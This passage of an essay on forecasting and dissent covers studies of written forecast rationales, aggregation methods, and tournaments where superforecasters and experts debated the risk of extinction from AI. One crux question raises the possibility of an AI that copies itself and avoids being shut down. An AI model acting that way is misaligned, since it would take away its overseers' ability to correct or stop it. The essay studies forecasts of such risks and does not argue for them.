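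Another advantage of a software forecast over a panel's is that everyone can find out what went into it. If the software uses only past sales, a manager who knows about next month's promotion can be sure that the forecast doesn't allow for it, and giving "promotion" as the reason is enough to justify changing the forecast. The forecaster at 30% can be equally sure that the panel hasn't allowed for her evidence only if the panel has said what it took into account.

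## What 55,000 written explanations show about accuracy

If the forecaster at 30% writes down her reasons, her readers still have to judge whether they are good. Forecasting tournaments can test such judgments, because many entrants submit a written explanation, or rationale, with their probability, and the organisers later learn what happened. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used one of the largest collections of these rationales to test whether the way people explain a forecast predicts its accuracy.

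### Explained forecasts against the local crowd

The collection comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants forecast political, economic and security events, such as whether six-country talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. The organisers encouraged them to explain their forecasts but didn't require it, and many of the 424,764 rationales contain almost no explanation. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times.

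The researchers kept only yes-or-no questions, rationales of at least ten words, and each person's first rationale on a question, since later ones often just noted that time had passed. This left 55,463 forecasts on 368 questions. Half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer.

The researchers compared each forecast with the "local crowd", the median of the eleven forecasts before it. They subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive result means the forecaster did better. A forecaster at 30% when the crowd is at 3% gains 0.45 if the event happens and loses 0.09 if it doesn't.

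Of the 55,463 forecasts, 43% beat the local crowd, 9% tied with it and 48% did worse. Two forecasts of the same event tie only if they are identical, so about 47% of the forecasts that differed from the crowd's were more accurate. The average score was −0.04 because the losses were larger than the gains. Anyone who copied the crowd's median would have scored zero and beaten the average person who wrote an explanation.

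This is unsurprising, because the median combines eleven people's judgements. The researchers intended it only as a running measure of how hard each question was, not as the best possible aggregate. So a reader who knows only that a forecaster disagrees with the crowd and has written a few lines about it should expect her to do slightly worse than the crowd. This leaves open whether reading those lines helps.

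### Sixty patterns of reasoning

The researchers listed sixty patterns from research on judgement, such as using statistics, relying on gut feeling or considering only evidence for one side. They gave the language model GPT-4o each question, forecast and rationale, and had it score every pattern as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), at a cost of about $400. They dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales and used a regression to combine the rest into one quality score. They repeatedly fitted the regression to four-fifths of the data and used it to predict accuracy in the remaining fifth, so that each test used data the regression had not been fitted to.

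The quality score had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy for single forecasts. When the researchers averaged each forecaster's scores and results over a season, the correlation was 0.51. Older methods, which mostly count types of words, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. Squaring the quality score's correlations shows that it accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts and 26% between forecasters.

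The correlation is higher for forecasters than for single forecasts because luck matters less over many questions. Suppose one forecaster says 10% for events that really have a 10% chance, while another says 30%. On any one question, the better forecaster is 90% likely to get the better score, but the other wins by a lot when the event happens. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.12 from question to question. Averaged over 36 independent questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, so the advantage is much easier to see. No method of reading explanations can remove the luck from a single outcome, so even an excellent method would have a fairly low correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts.

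The table shows the weights the regression gave some of the patterns. Each weight is the predicted change in accuracy when a pattern is one standard deviation more prominent. Accuracy is measured on a different scale in each column, so weights can be compared only within a column.

| Pattern in the rationale | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The number fits the explanation | +0.023 | +0.046 |
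| Takes account of the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Agrees with a teammate | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Calls an outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Considers only confirming evidence | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| The number does not fit the explanation | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Looks only at the case at hand | 0 | −0.027 |
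| Relies on gut feeling | −0.001 | 0 |

The best sign of an accurate forecast was agreement between the explanation and the probability. A forecaster who writes that an event is very unlikely and then enters 40% has made a mistake in one or the other, and a reader can spot it without knowing the subject.

Gut feeling has almost no weight in the table, but considered alone it was among the clearest signs of poor accuracy. Rationales that relied on it also tended to oversimplify and lack facts, so it added little to a regression that already included those patterns. Few people predict coups and treaties often enough to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition.

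Reading much into any one weight is risky, because two nearly identical descriptions can have opposite weights. Extreme confidence counts against a forecast, while calling an outcome inevitable or impossible counts in its favour. The researchers had not predicted the direction of the second pattern, because such language might be justified or exaggerated. For most other patterns, they had predicted whether the correlation would be positive or negative, and they were right about more than 90% of the clear results.

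Forecasters who often relied on the inside view alone, reasoning from the case at hand without asking how similar cases turned out, were less accurate. An earlier study cited in the paper likewise found that comparing a question with similar past cases was among the best signs of an accurate forecaster. Yet only 19% of rationales used past data or statistics, while 77% gave a cause that would affect the outcome. A forecaster with a detailed personal model of how a bank's collapse would spread should therefore also say how often banks of that kind have collapsed.

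### Bad explanations tell readers more than good ones

To see where the quality score was useful, the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups, from the worst explained to the best, and did the same for forecasters. For each third of these groups, the table shows how much average accuracy improved from the lowest group to the highest.

| | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
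| Single forecasts | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Forecasts in the worst-explained group averaged −0.13 against the local crowd. The average rose to −0.04 by the third group and changed little after that. A very bad explanation was therefore a useful warning of a less accurate forecast, but forecasts with average and excellent explanations did about equally well.

The better-explained forecasts didn't beat the crowd on average either. Given the overall average of −0.04 and the figures for the bottom third, the other two-thirds must also have averaged slightly below zero. A good explanation removed most of a forecaster's expected disadvantage, but on that basis alone, the median of eleven other forecasts was still the better choice.

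Forecasters' accuracy kept improving as the quality of their explanations rose. Those in the lowest group were 0.19 standard deviations less accurate than the average participant, while those in the third group were 0.05 more accurate, with smaller gains in the groups above. So someone who regularly explains her forecasts well is likely to be a better forecaster, but readers need to see many of her explanations to judge this, because the researchers included only people who wrote at least ten in a season.

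The asymmetry probably exists because some mistakes, such as a contradiction or a complete lack of evidence, are visible in the text. A forecaster who avoids these may still have to choose between 10% and 20%, and equally sensible paragraphs could support either number. If the forecaster at 30% explains herself badly, her readers have a good reason to stay with the panel's 3%. A good explanation gives them less reason to dismiss her, but they still need some other reason to prefer her number.

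### Human readers like length

People who read forecasts usually judge explanations themselves instead of using a language model. In the tournament's last season, the organisers showed selected rationales to other forecasters, who rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. These raters had already made forecasts on the same questions, and they followed a checklist from the project's training course. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

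For individual forecasts, the average rating correlated with accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score on the same rationales. For forecasters, the correlations were closer, at 0.40 for the rating and 0.50 for the model's score, and with only 141 people the difference could be due to chance.

Raters noticed many of the signs of an accurate or inaccurate forecast. They preferred facts to vague generalities and marked down gut feeling and oversimplification. But they also liked long explanations. The square root of a rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating and −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. Raters hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast once the researchers took the other patterns into account. They often disagreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two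 raters' scores.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the raters, because they saw only the text, while the language model also saw the probability. They couldn't tell how well the probability fitted the explanation, and that fit was the best sign of accuracy in the full data. Their preference for longer explanations is still a problem for anyone who asks dissenters to explain themselves, since a dissenter can make a better impression by writing more without being more likely to be right.

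In the full data, forecasters who wrote more on average were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24, perhaps because they put more effort into forecasting. But this correlation is with a forecaster's average length, and a reader who has only one long explanation can't tell whether it is typical of the writer.

### A test on new questions

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they could have included the outcomes of the tournament's questions and led the model to give better scores to people who were right. To rule this out, the researchers applied the same regression to 42,809 rationales from a newer experiment, which had different forecasters and questions that resolved in summer 2025. Participants in that experiment gave a range of values for each quantity instead of a probability.

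The language model's correlations were only slightly lower than before, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so knowledge of the outcomes can't explain most of the original result. Human ratings did better than the model on single forecasts this time, at 0.19, but worse on forecasters, at 0.33. Raters in this experiment were asked how helpful an explanation was for updating their own forecasts, which may be a better question than whether it followed a checklist. They still rated longer explanations higher.

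So human readers aren't always worse than the language model at judging a single explanation. The model also gave sensible answers only when it could compare related patterns. In a check on 500 rationales, the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, and for 497 rationales it answered that the number clearly failed to fit the explanation.

### Whether explaining made anyone more accurate

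These findings don't show that explaining a forecast makes it more accurate, because participants in the tournament chose whether to write a rationale. Goodwin, by contrast, assigned some sales forecasters to explain their forecasts and others not to. People in the tournament who wrote at least ten usable rationales in a season were 0.13 standard deviations more accurate than the average participant. Writing may have helped them, but keen forecasters may also write more and do more research.

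The study also leaves out the forecasters who matter most for the case against the justification norm. A forecaster with a reliable hunch she couldn't explain might have left the box empty or typed three words, and the researchers excluded her either way, so the study can't show how accurate unexplained forecasts were. The researchers also note that a rationale may omit reasoning that is hard to put into words, or include reasons the writer thought of only after choosing a number.

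The closest thing to an experiment came from the tournament's training course, which taught randomly chosen participants about base rates, averaging and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who had no training. The trained group used more facts and statistics in their rationales and wrote about 50% more, but the two groups' accuracy was almost identical (−0.12 and −0.13). The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and in one season the trained group did look better. But training can evidently improve people's explanations without much effect on their forecasts, so an organisation that starts to demand good explanations may get them with little gain in accuracy.

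The study also doesn't test open dissent. One of the sixty patterns was disagreeing with a teammate's point, but the researchers dropped it because it appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Agreeing with a teammate was a good sign for accuracy, but the data don't show whether disagreeing was a good or bad one. The 48% who did worse than the local crowd include people who were one percentage point away from the crowd's forecast and people who may not have known what that forecast was. The forecaster at 30% has seen the panel's 3% and rejected it, which is different and probably rarer.

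A forecaster's track record predicts her accuracy better than the quality of her explanations does. From one season to the next, past accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with later accuracy, compared with 0.55 for explanation quality. But explanations are available from the start, which could make them valuable for events with no precedent, where nobody has a record. So far the evidence comes from questions that resolved within months, and the signs of a good explanation may be different for events decades away.

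### Combining forecasts with the help of their text

Readers can use explanations to decide whose forecasts should count for more in the average, rather than choosing between the forecaster and the crowd. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, tried this with 96,664 forecasts on 441 yes-or-no questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They trained a neural network to predict the answer to each question on every day it was open, and compared it with a vote in which each forecast counted in proportion to its probability. The table shows the share of days on which each method was right, for the 88 questions they kept for testing.

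| | All questions | Easiest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 78.0% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 29.3% |
| Network with forecasts and question | 79.4% | 94.6% | 88.0% | 78.0% | 58.7% |
| Network that also reads explanations | 81.3% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 78.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the large improvement on the hardest questions has little to do with explanations. The researchers ranked questions by how often simple votes got them wrong, so the vote was bound to do badly on the hardest quarter, where a coin toss would have been right half the time. Without any explanations, the network was right on 58.7% of days for these questions. Including explanations added about six points on these questions and two points overall. On the easier three-quarters, the network did worse than the vote with or without them. It also did worse in the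 last quarter of the time a question was open, when the crowd had more evidence and was usually right.

Kotamraju and Blanco then read 400 explanations from days when their network was wrong, half from correct forecasts and half from wrong ones. The explanations for wrong forecasts more often lacked a logical argument (62.5% versus 47.5%) and more often referred to earlier forecasts (31.5% versus 16%). They were also shorter, which seems to conflict with the finding that length hardly matters. But Karvetski and colleagues had excluded explanations of fewer than ten words, and those may account for much of the difference.

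The 47.5% figure is a reason to be cautious about ignoring forecasts without arguments. In this sample, ignoring them would have removed more wrong forecasts than right ones, but also nearly half of the right ones.

Karvetski and colleagues tested a simpler way to use explanations. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, selected the best ten or twenty by some measure, and combined them. Choosing forecasters who had a good record or whose explanations were good on average made the combined forecast more accurate. Choosing forecasts by their individual explanations helped little, especially when the researchers used the median. Poor explanations are mainly a sign of bad forecasts, and the median already limits the effect of extreme ones.

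Another approach is to make forecasters argue before they give a number. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) illustrates this with the question of whether Japan would cancel or postpone the 2020 Olympics. The group starts with a forecast of 15%, and someone proposes 75% because a poll shows that most of the public want the games cancelled. Others argue that this is too high or too low, and everyone votes on the supporting and opposing arguments. The system then blocks any forecast that contradicts the forecaster's arguments and votes, and combines the rest. For example, someone who accepts only the arguments for a figure below 75% can't forecast 90%.

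Irwin and colleagues claim only that their evaluation points to a potential gain in accuracy. The later finding that forecasts are worse when they don't fit their explanations gives the idea some support. Requiring this consistency is also a mild form of the justification norm, since dissenters don't have to convince anyone.

Explanations can also help identify forecasters who think alike. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) grouped 25 language models by how they reasoned on unrelated tasks and picked one typical model from each of three groups. These three predicted future events better than a vote of all 25. Picking the models that differed most from each other did not reliably help, which fits the earlier point that a dissenter has to be reasonably accurate as well as different. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) similarly found that three different models became more accurate after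 reviewing each other's forecasts, while identical models did not.

Reasons may be useful even if nobody judges their quality. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model each expert's belief mathematically as a combination of separate pieces of information, some of which other experts also have. An expert's reasons show later experts which of her pieces they already have, so they can avoid the double counting in the merger example.

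But writing takes effort, so Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying each expert according to how much her report improves the prediction of a supervisor who combines all the reports. A bare number would change the supervisor's prediction just as much as an explained one, so experts would have no incentive to explain. The supervisor must therefore commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons. The researchers show that if the supervisor does this and the experts expect each other to be honest, no expert can do better by lying or leaving out her reasons.

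This strict justification norm is meant to make people share what they know, not to weed out bad forecasts. In the model it loses no information, because every expert can explain everything she knows. The nurses who sensed infections could not do so at first.

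## The tournament in which superforecasters and experts did not persuade each other

Srinivasan and colleagues showed in theory how to pay experts for giving their reasons. Three years earlier, one of those colleagues, Ezra Karger, had worked on a tournament that offered money for good reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100, and rewarded them for persuading each other. This was similar to Gregory Lewis's advice that dissenters publish their evidence and see how far the experts move, but on a large scale and with two groups that could each claim to be the experts.

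### Who took part and what earned a reward

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its findings on biological risks with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts reverse these figures, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, which supports her count. The superforecasters had earned the title in a 2015 study or done very well in later tournaments. The organisers recruited the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The experts therefore can't be taken to represent their fields as a whole.

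*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Recording forecasts before any discussion avoids the problem of panel members adjusting to each other before their views are recorded. Each team also wrote a shared document with the best argument for its median forecast, plausible arguments for higher and lower ones, and the main points still in dispute.

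It is easy to reward accuracy on questions that resolve within two years, but impractical on questions that resolve in 2100. For long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgements. Each participant gave her own probability of extinction and predicted what other participants would say. Those who predicted the others' answers well and wrote persuasive rationales could earn bonuses.

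The hope is that a forecaster who expects the others to think carefully will have to think carefully herself to predict their answers. But if everyone else is wrong, she earns more by predicting their mistake. She can still give a dissenting number of her own without penalty, but the scheme doesn't reward her if it turns out to be right.

### Months of argument and almost no movement

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts in the last row are the AI specialists.

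| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI specialists put the odds of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they were offered money for persuading others.

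The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. This could mean careful thinkers worry less. It could also mean people who gave low numbers assumed others would do the same, and were right because most of the superforecasters did.

Small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in a separate survey, people who answered in odds gave figures about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format probably mattered less to the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed views. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change the participants' risk estimates a great deal.

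Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians methodically weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when results are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

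Both findings fit the explanation, but they also fit other explanations. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years. The participants who worried most and least about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run questions, so they may have had little to argue about on those questions. People who turn out to be right can also overestimate how many others agree with them. And the findings concern only the worried side, though the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either.

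### What it was like to take part

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, blames the debate for the two groups' failure to persuade each other. Scott Alexander quotes him at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. The discussion lasted nearly three months, but he says it achieved little after the first couple of weeks. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked everyone to work on at least fifteen. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

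Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier hype that had ended in disappointment. McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed, and in 2022 he did not yet have much evidence that he could put into words. He found their suspicion understandable for anyone who followed AI through the headlines, which had carried exaggerated promises for about 75 years. But he thought the industry had quickly switched from overselling its progress to underselling it, which industries seldom do.

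McCluskey had one success, with a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the participant began to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that he had other doubts of the same kind that he never got around to describing. Progress was possible here because the sceptic could say what troubled him, whereas the justification norm usually puts the burden of explanation on the person who departs from the consensus.

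Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and working in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects adequately in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Another said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A sceptical participant thought that most of those who worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not addressed the best criticisms of their view.

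A commenter puts the tournament's dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which would leave about forty experts at the end. The same commenter suggests that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers may be more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues.

### Twenty-two people and one question

The institute then organised a smaller project that avoided several of these problems. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the project, calls the two groups "skeptics" and "concerned".

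The participants read background material, made forecasts and talked online and by video for eight weeks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. All figures in the table except membership are medians.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two experts | Eleven experts |
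| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group moved by five percentage points, but many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their forecasts. The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. Even an argument that the sceptics thought strong enough to multiply their odds by ten would have raised their forecast only to about 1.2%. So the failure to converge doesn't prove that participants found the arguments worthless, although the sceptics' median rose by much less than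 a factor of ten.

The table also shows that the groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work this century, and they gave fairly similar probabilities to severe harm within a thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed largely about timing. The concerned group thought control of the future would pass to AI within decades, while the sceptics thought it would take centuries. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that people would remain necessary for many less common tasks.

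### How to measure a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030, so that events could narrow the disagreement that argument had not. A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public archive of the project's data and code, illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster called Eve. She sees a 3% chance of AI doom and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If she would still say 3% after such an attack, the question has no value as a crux for her.

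Narrowing the gap between two people's forecasts is hard. Take a concerned forecaster at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they consider whether testers will find a dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find it | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 26% | 0.3% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 16% | 0.1% |

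The concerned forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average exactly her current 20% (0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16%). The sceptic's average exactly his current 0.12%. They must, because a forecaster who expected the news to raise her estimate on balance should raise it now. Neither can expect their own view to move towards the other's, but each can expect the other's view to move. The sceptic thinks the testers will probably find nothing, so he expects her estimate to fall to about 17%. Someone who gives the discovery a 25% chance, midway between theirs, would expect the gap of 19.9 points to shrink by about 1.5.

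The real cruxes did about as well. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, one of the top cruxes was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. By another measure, at least half of each group had a question whose answer would give them at least 5% to 10% as much information as knowing whether AI would cause the catastrophe.

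The institute adds that nobody should have expected much more, because if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) continued the search in *Conditional Trees*, where interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 more questions.

The concerned group's best cruxes mostly involved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly tried to gain power. Much-debated topics such as AI's effects on the economy in the next few years, and its progress in many abilities, were weak cruxes for both groups. Two people can therefore argue at length about how fast AI is improving without addressing why they disagree about extinction.

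### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. There are 172 questions rather than 59 when they are divided more finely. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

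But they differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
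| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. In each row, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this would be double counting, because language models improved faster than expected and that probably explains all four results. If we count them as a single finding, someone who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now give the experts' view a probability of about 70% to 80%.

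The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. This is a reason not to treat their success with AI as a sign of better judgement in general.

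The medians of the participants' forecasts were more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, as one would expect from averaging. But individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change method, but they did not beat the trend method. The simple methods did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would presumably do equally well on a question about extinction every year until extinction occurred.

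The short-run results did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, though the institute had hoped they would. Correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not clearly differ from the least accurate quarter in their view of the risks. The accuracy score covers bioweapons, hydrogen and carbon capture as well as AI, so it may be a poor guide to who understands AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

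### Poor reasons, poor listening or different starting points

In both projects, the two sides explained their reasons at length but did not persuade each other. This suggests that giving reasons is not enough to bring capable people to agree.

Poor listening is a plausible explanation for the lack of persuasion in the tournament, since participants describe late replies and silent teammates. It is less convincing for the adversarial collaboration, where participants spent 25 to 100 hours on one question. The institute found that the groups there could summarise each other's arguments well, but they hardly converged either. However, the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result doesn't show how a typical superforecaster would have responded.

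A commenter on the institute's post also noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the group's own first claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments because a chain of five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has only a 33% chance of being right as a whole. But if survival requires five independent safeguards to work, and each is 80% likely to, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Either side can therefore use this calculation if it can describe the other's outcome as the one that needs everything to go as planned.

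Unfamiliarity with the arguments may matter more among experts who were in neither project. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who hear them, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. The sceptics in the collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and stayed near 0.1%, which fits the second explanation better.

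Some evidence suggests that both sides' reasons were poor. The superforecasters suspected that AI progress was mostly hype, which now looks wrong. McCluskey rejected that view without being able to explain why, and he seems to have been right. He attributed perhaps half of the disagreement about AI's impact to different views of how powerful AI would become. But in the collaboration, progress in many abilities was a weak crux, which suggests that being right about AI's abilities doesn't settle the question of extinction.

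Williams notes that experts gave engineered pathogens a much higher chance of killing large numbers of people than superforecasters did, although the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks. She suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate to their estimates for the particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, a number that didn't fit its explanation was one sign of an inaccurate forecaster.

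Another commenter on the collaboration suggests that the concerned side relied on long arguments because people who predict an unprecedented event have more to explain than people who can point out that it has never happened. Someone else replies that this is probably true but doesn't help the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, he takes that as an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough to be an exception. He would have drawn a different lesson if the sceptics had raised their estimates even to 1% or 2%. His inference is weaker than it looks, because the superforecasters earned their records on short-run questions and those in the collaboration had been selected for their scepticism.

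The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. Both groups took an outside view, judging by how similar cases turned out, but they disagreed about which cases were similar. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that they also differed about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI, and that the sceptics generally saw the world as more resilient.

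In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general sense of how fragile the world is would explain this pattern better than an argument about AI alone. Such a sense is hard to put into words, and the institute asks how much beliefs about AI risk come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are difficult to articulate, or from motives unrelated to the truth. Robin Hanson's argument about priors implies that anyone who relies on such a worldview is claiming that its source is more reliable than the source of her opponent's. Neither side had a track record of predicting extinction risks to support that claim.

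The disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from different values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments prominent AI optimists and pessimists gave on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that the two sides differed mostly about causes and predictions rather than morality. The study covers only the reasons people state, which may not be the ones that formed their opinions.

Opponents also fail to persuade each other on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said that it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The institute's participants similarly learned that they disagreed more about when AI would do severe harm than about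 whether it would.

An outsider who trusts both groups equally might split the difference, as the equal weight view recommends. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%. Choosing between these figures requires some view of how the two groups went wrong, which their forecasts alone don't provide.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. By Yudkowsky's account of authority, it is reasonable for someone to treat such a change as evidence if they haven't heard the argument that caused it. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds, a good argument from outside may have little effect.

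## People who publish their own AI risk estimate beside the experts'

When the tournament's results came out in 2023, Scott Alexander thought there was a 33% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct. The specialists had said 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. In a post about the results, he wrote that the study made him uneasy and asked whether he could keep disagreeing with such a poll. He normally overrules experts either because their institutions have bad incentives or because they don't understand statistics and prediction very well. Neither reason applied here, because the organisers had paid people to argue well and more than half of the participants were superforecasters.

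### Why Alexander stopped at 20%

Alexander describes two theories of what to do next. On the inside view theory, he considers what the experts think and reports whatever probability his mind then produces, even if it is still 33%. On the outside view theory, he thinks of people who believe that NASA faked the moon landing. He wishes they would trust the experts over their own reasoning, so he would be a hypocrite if he didn't do the same when he disagreed with the experts.

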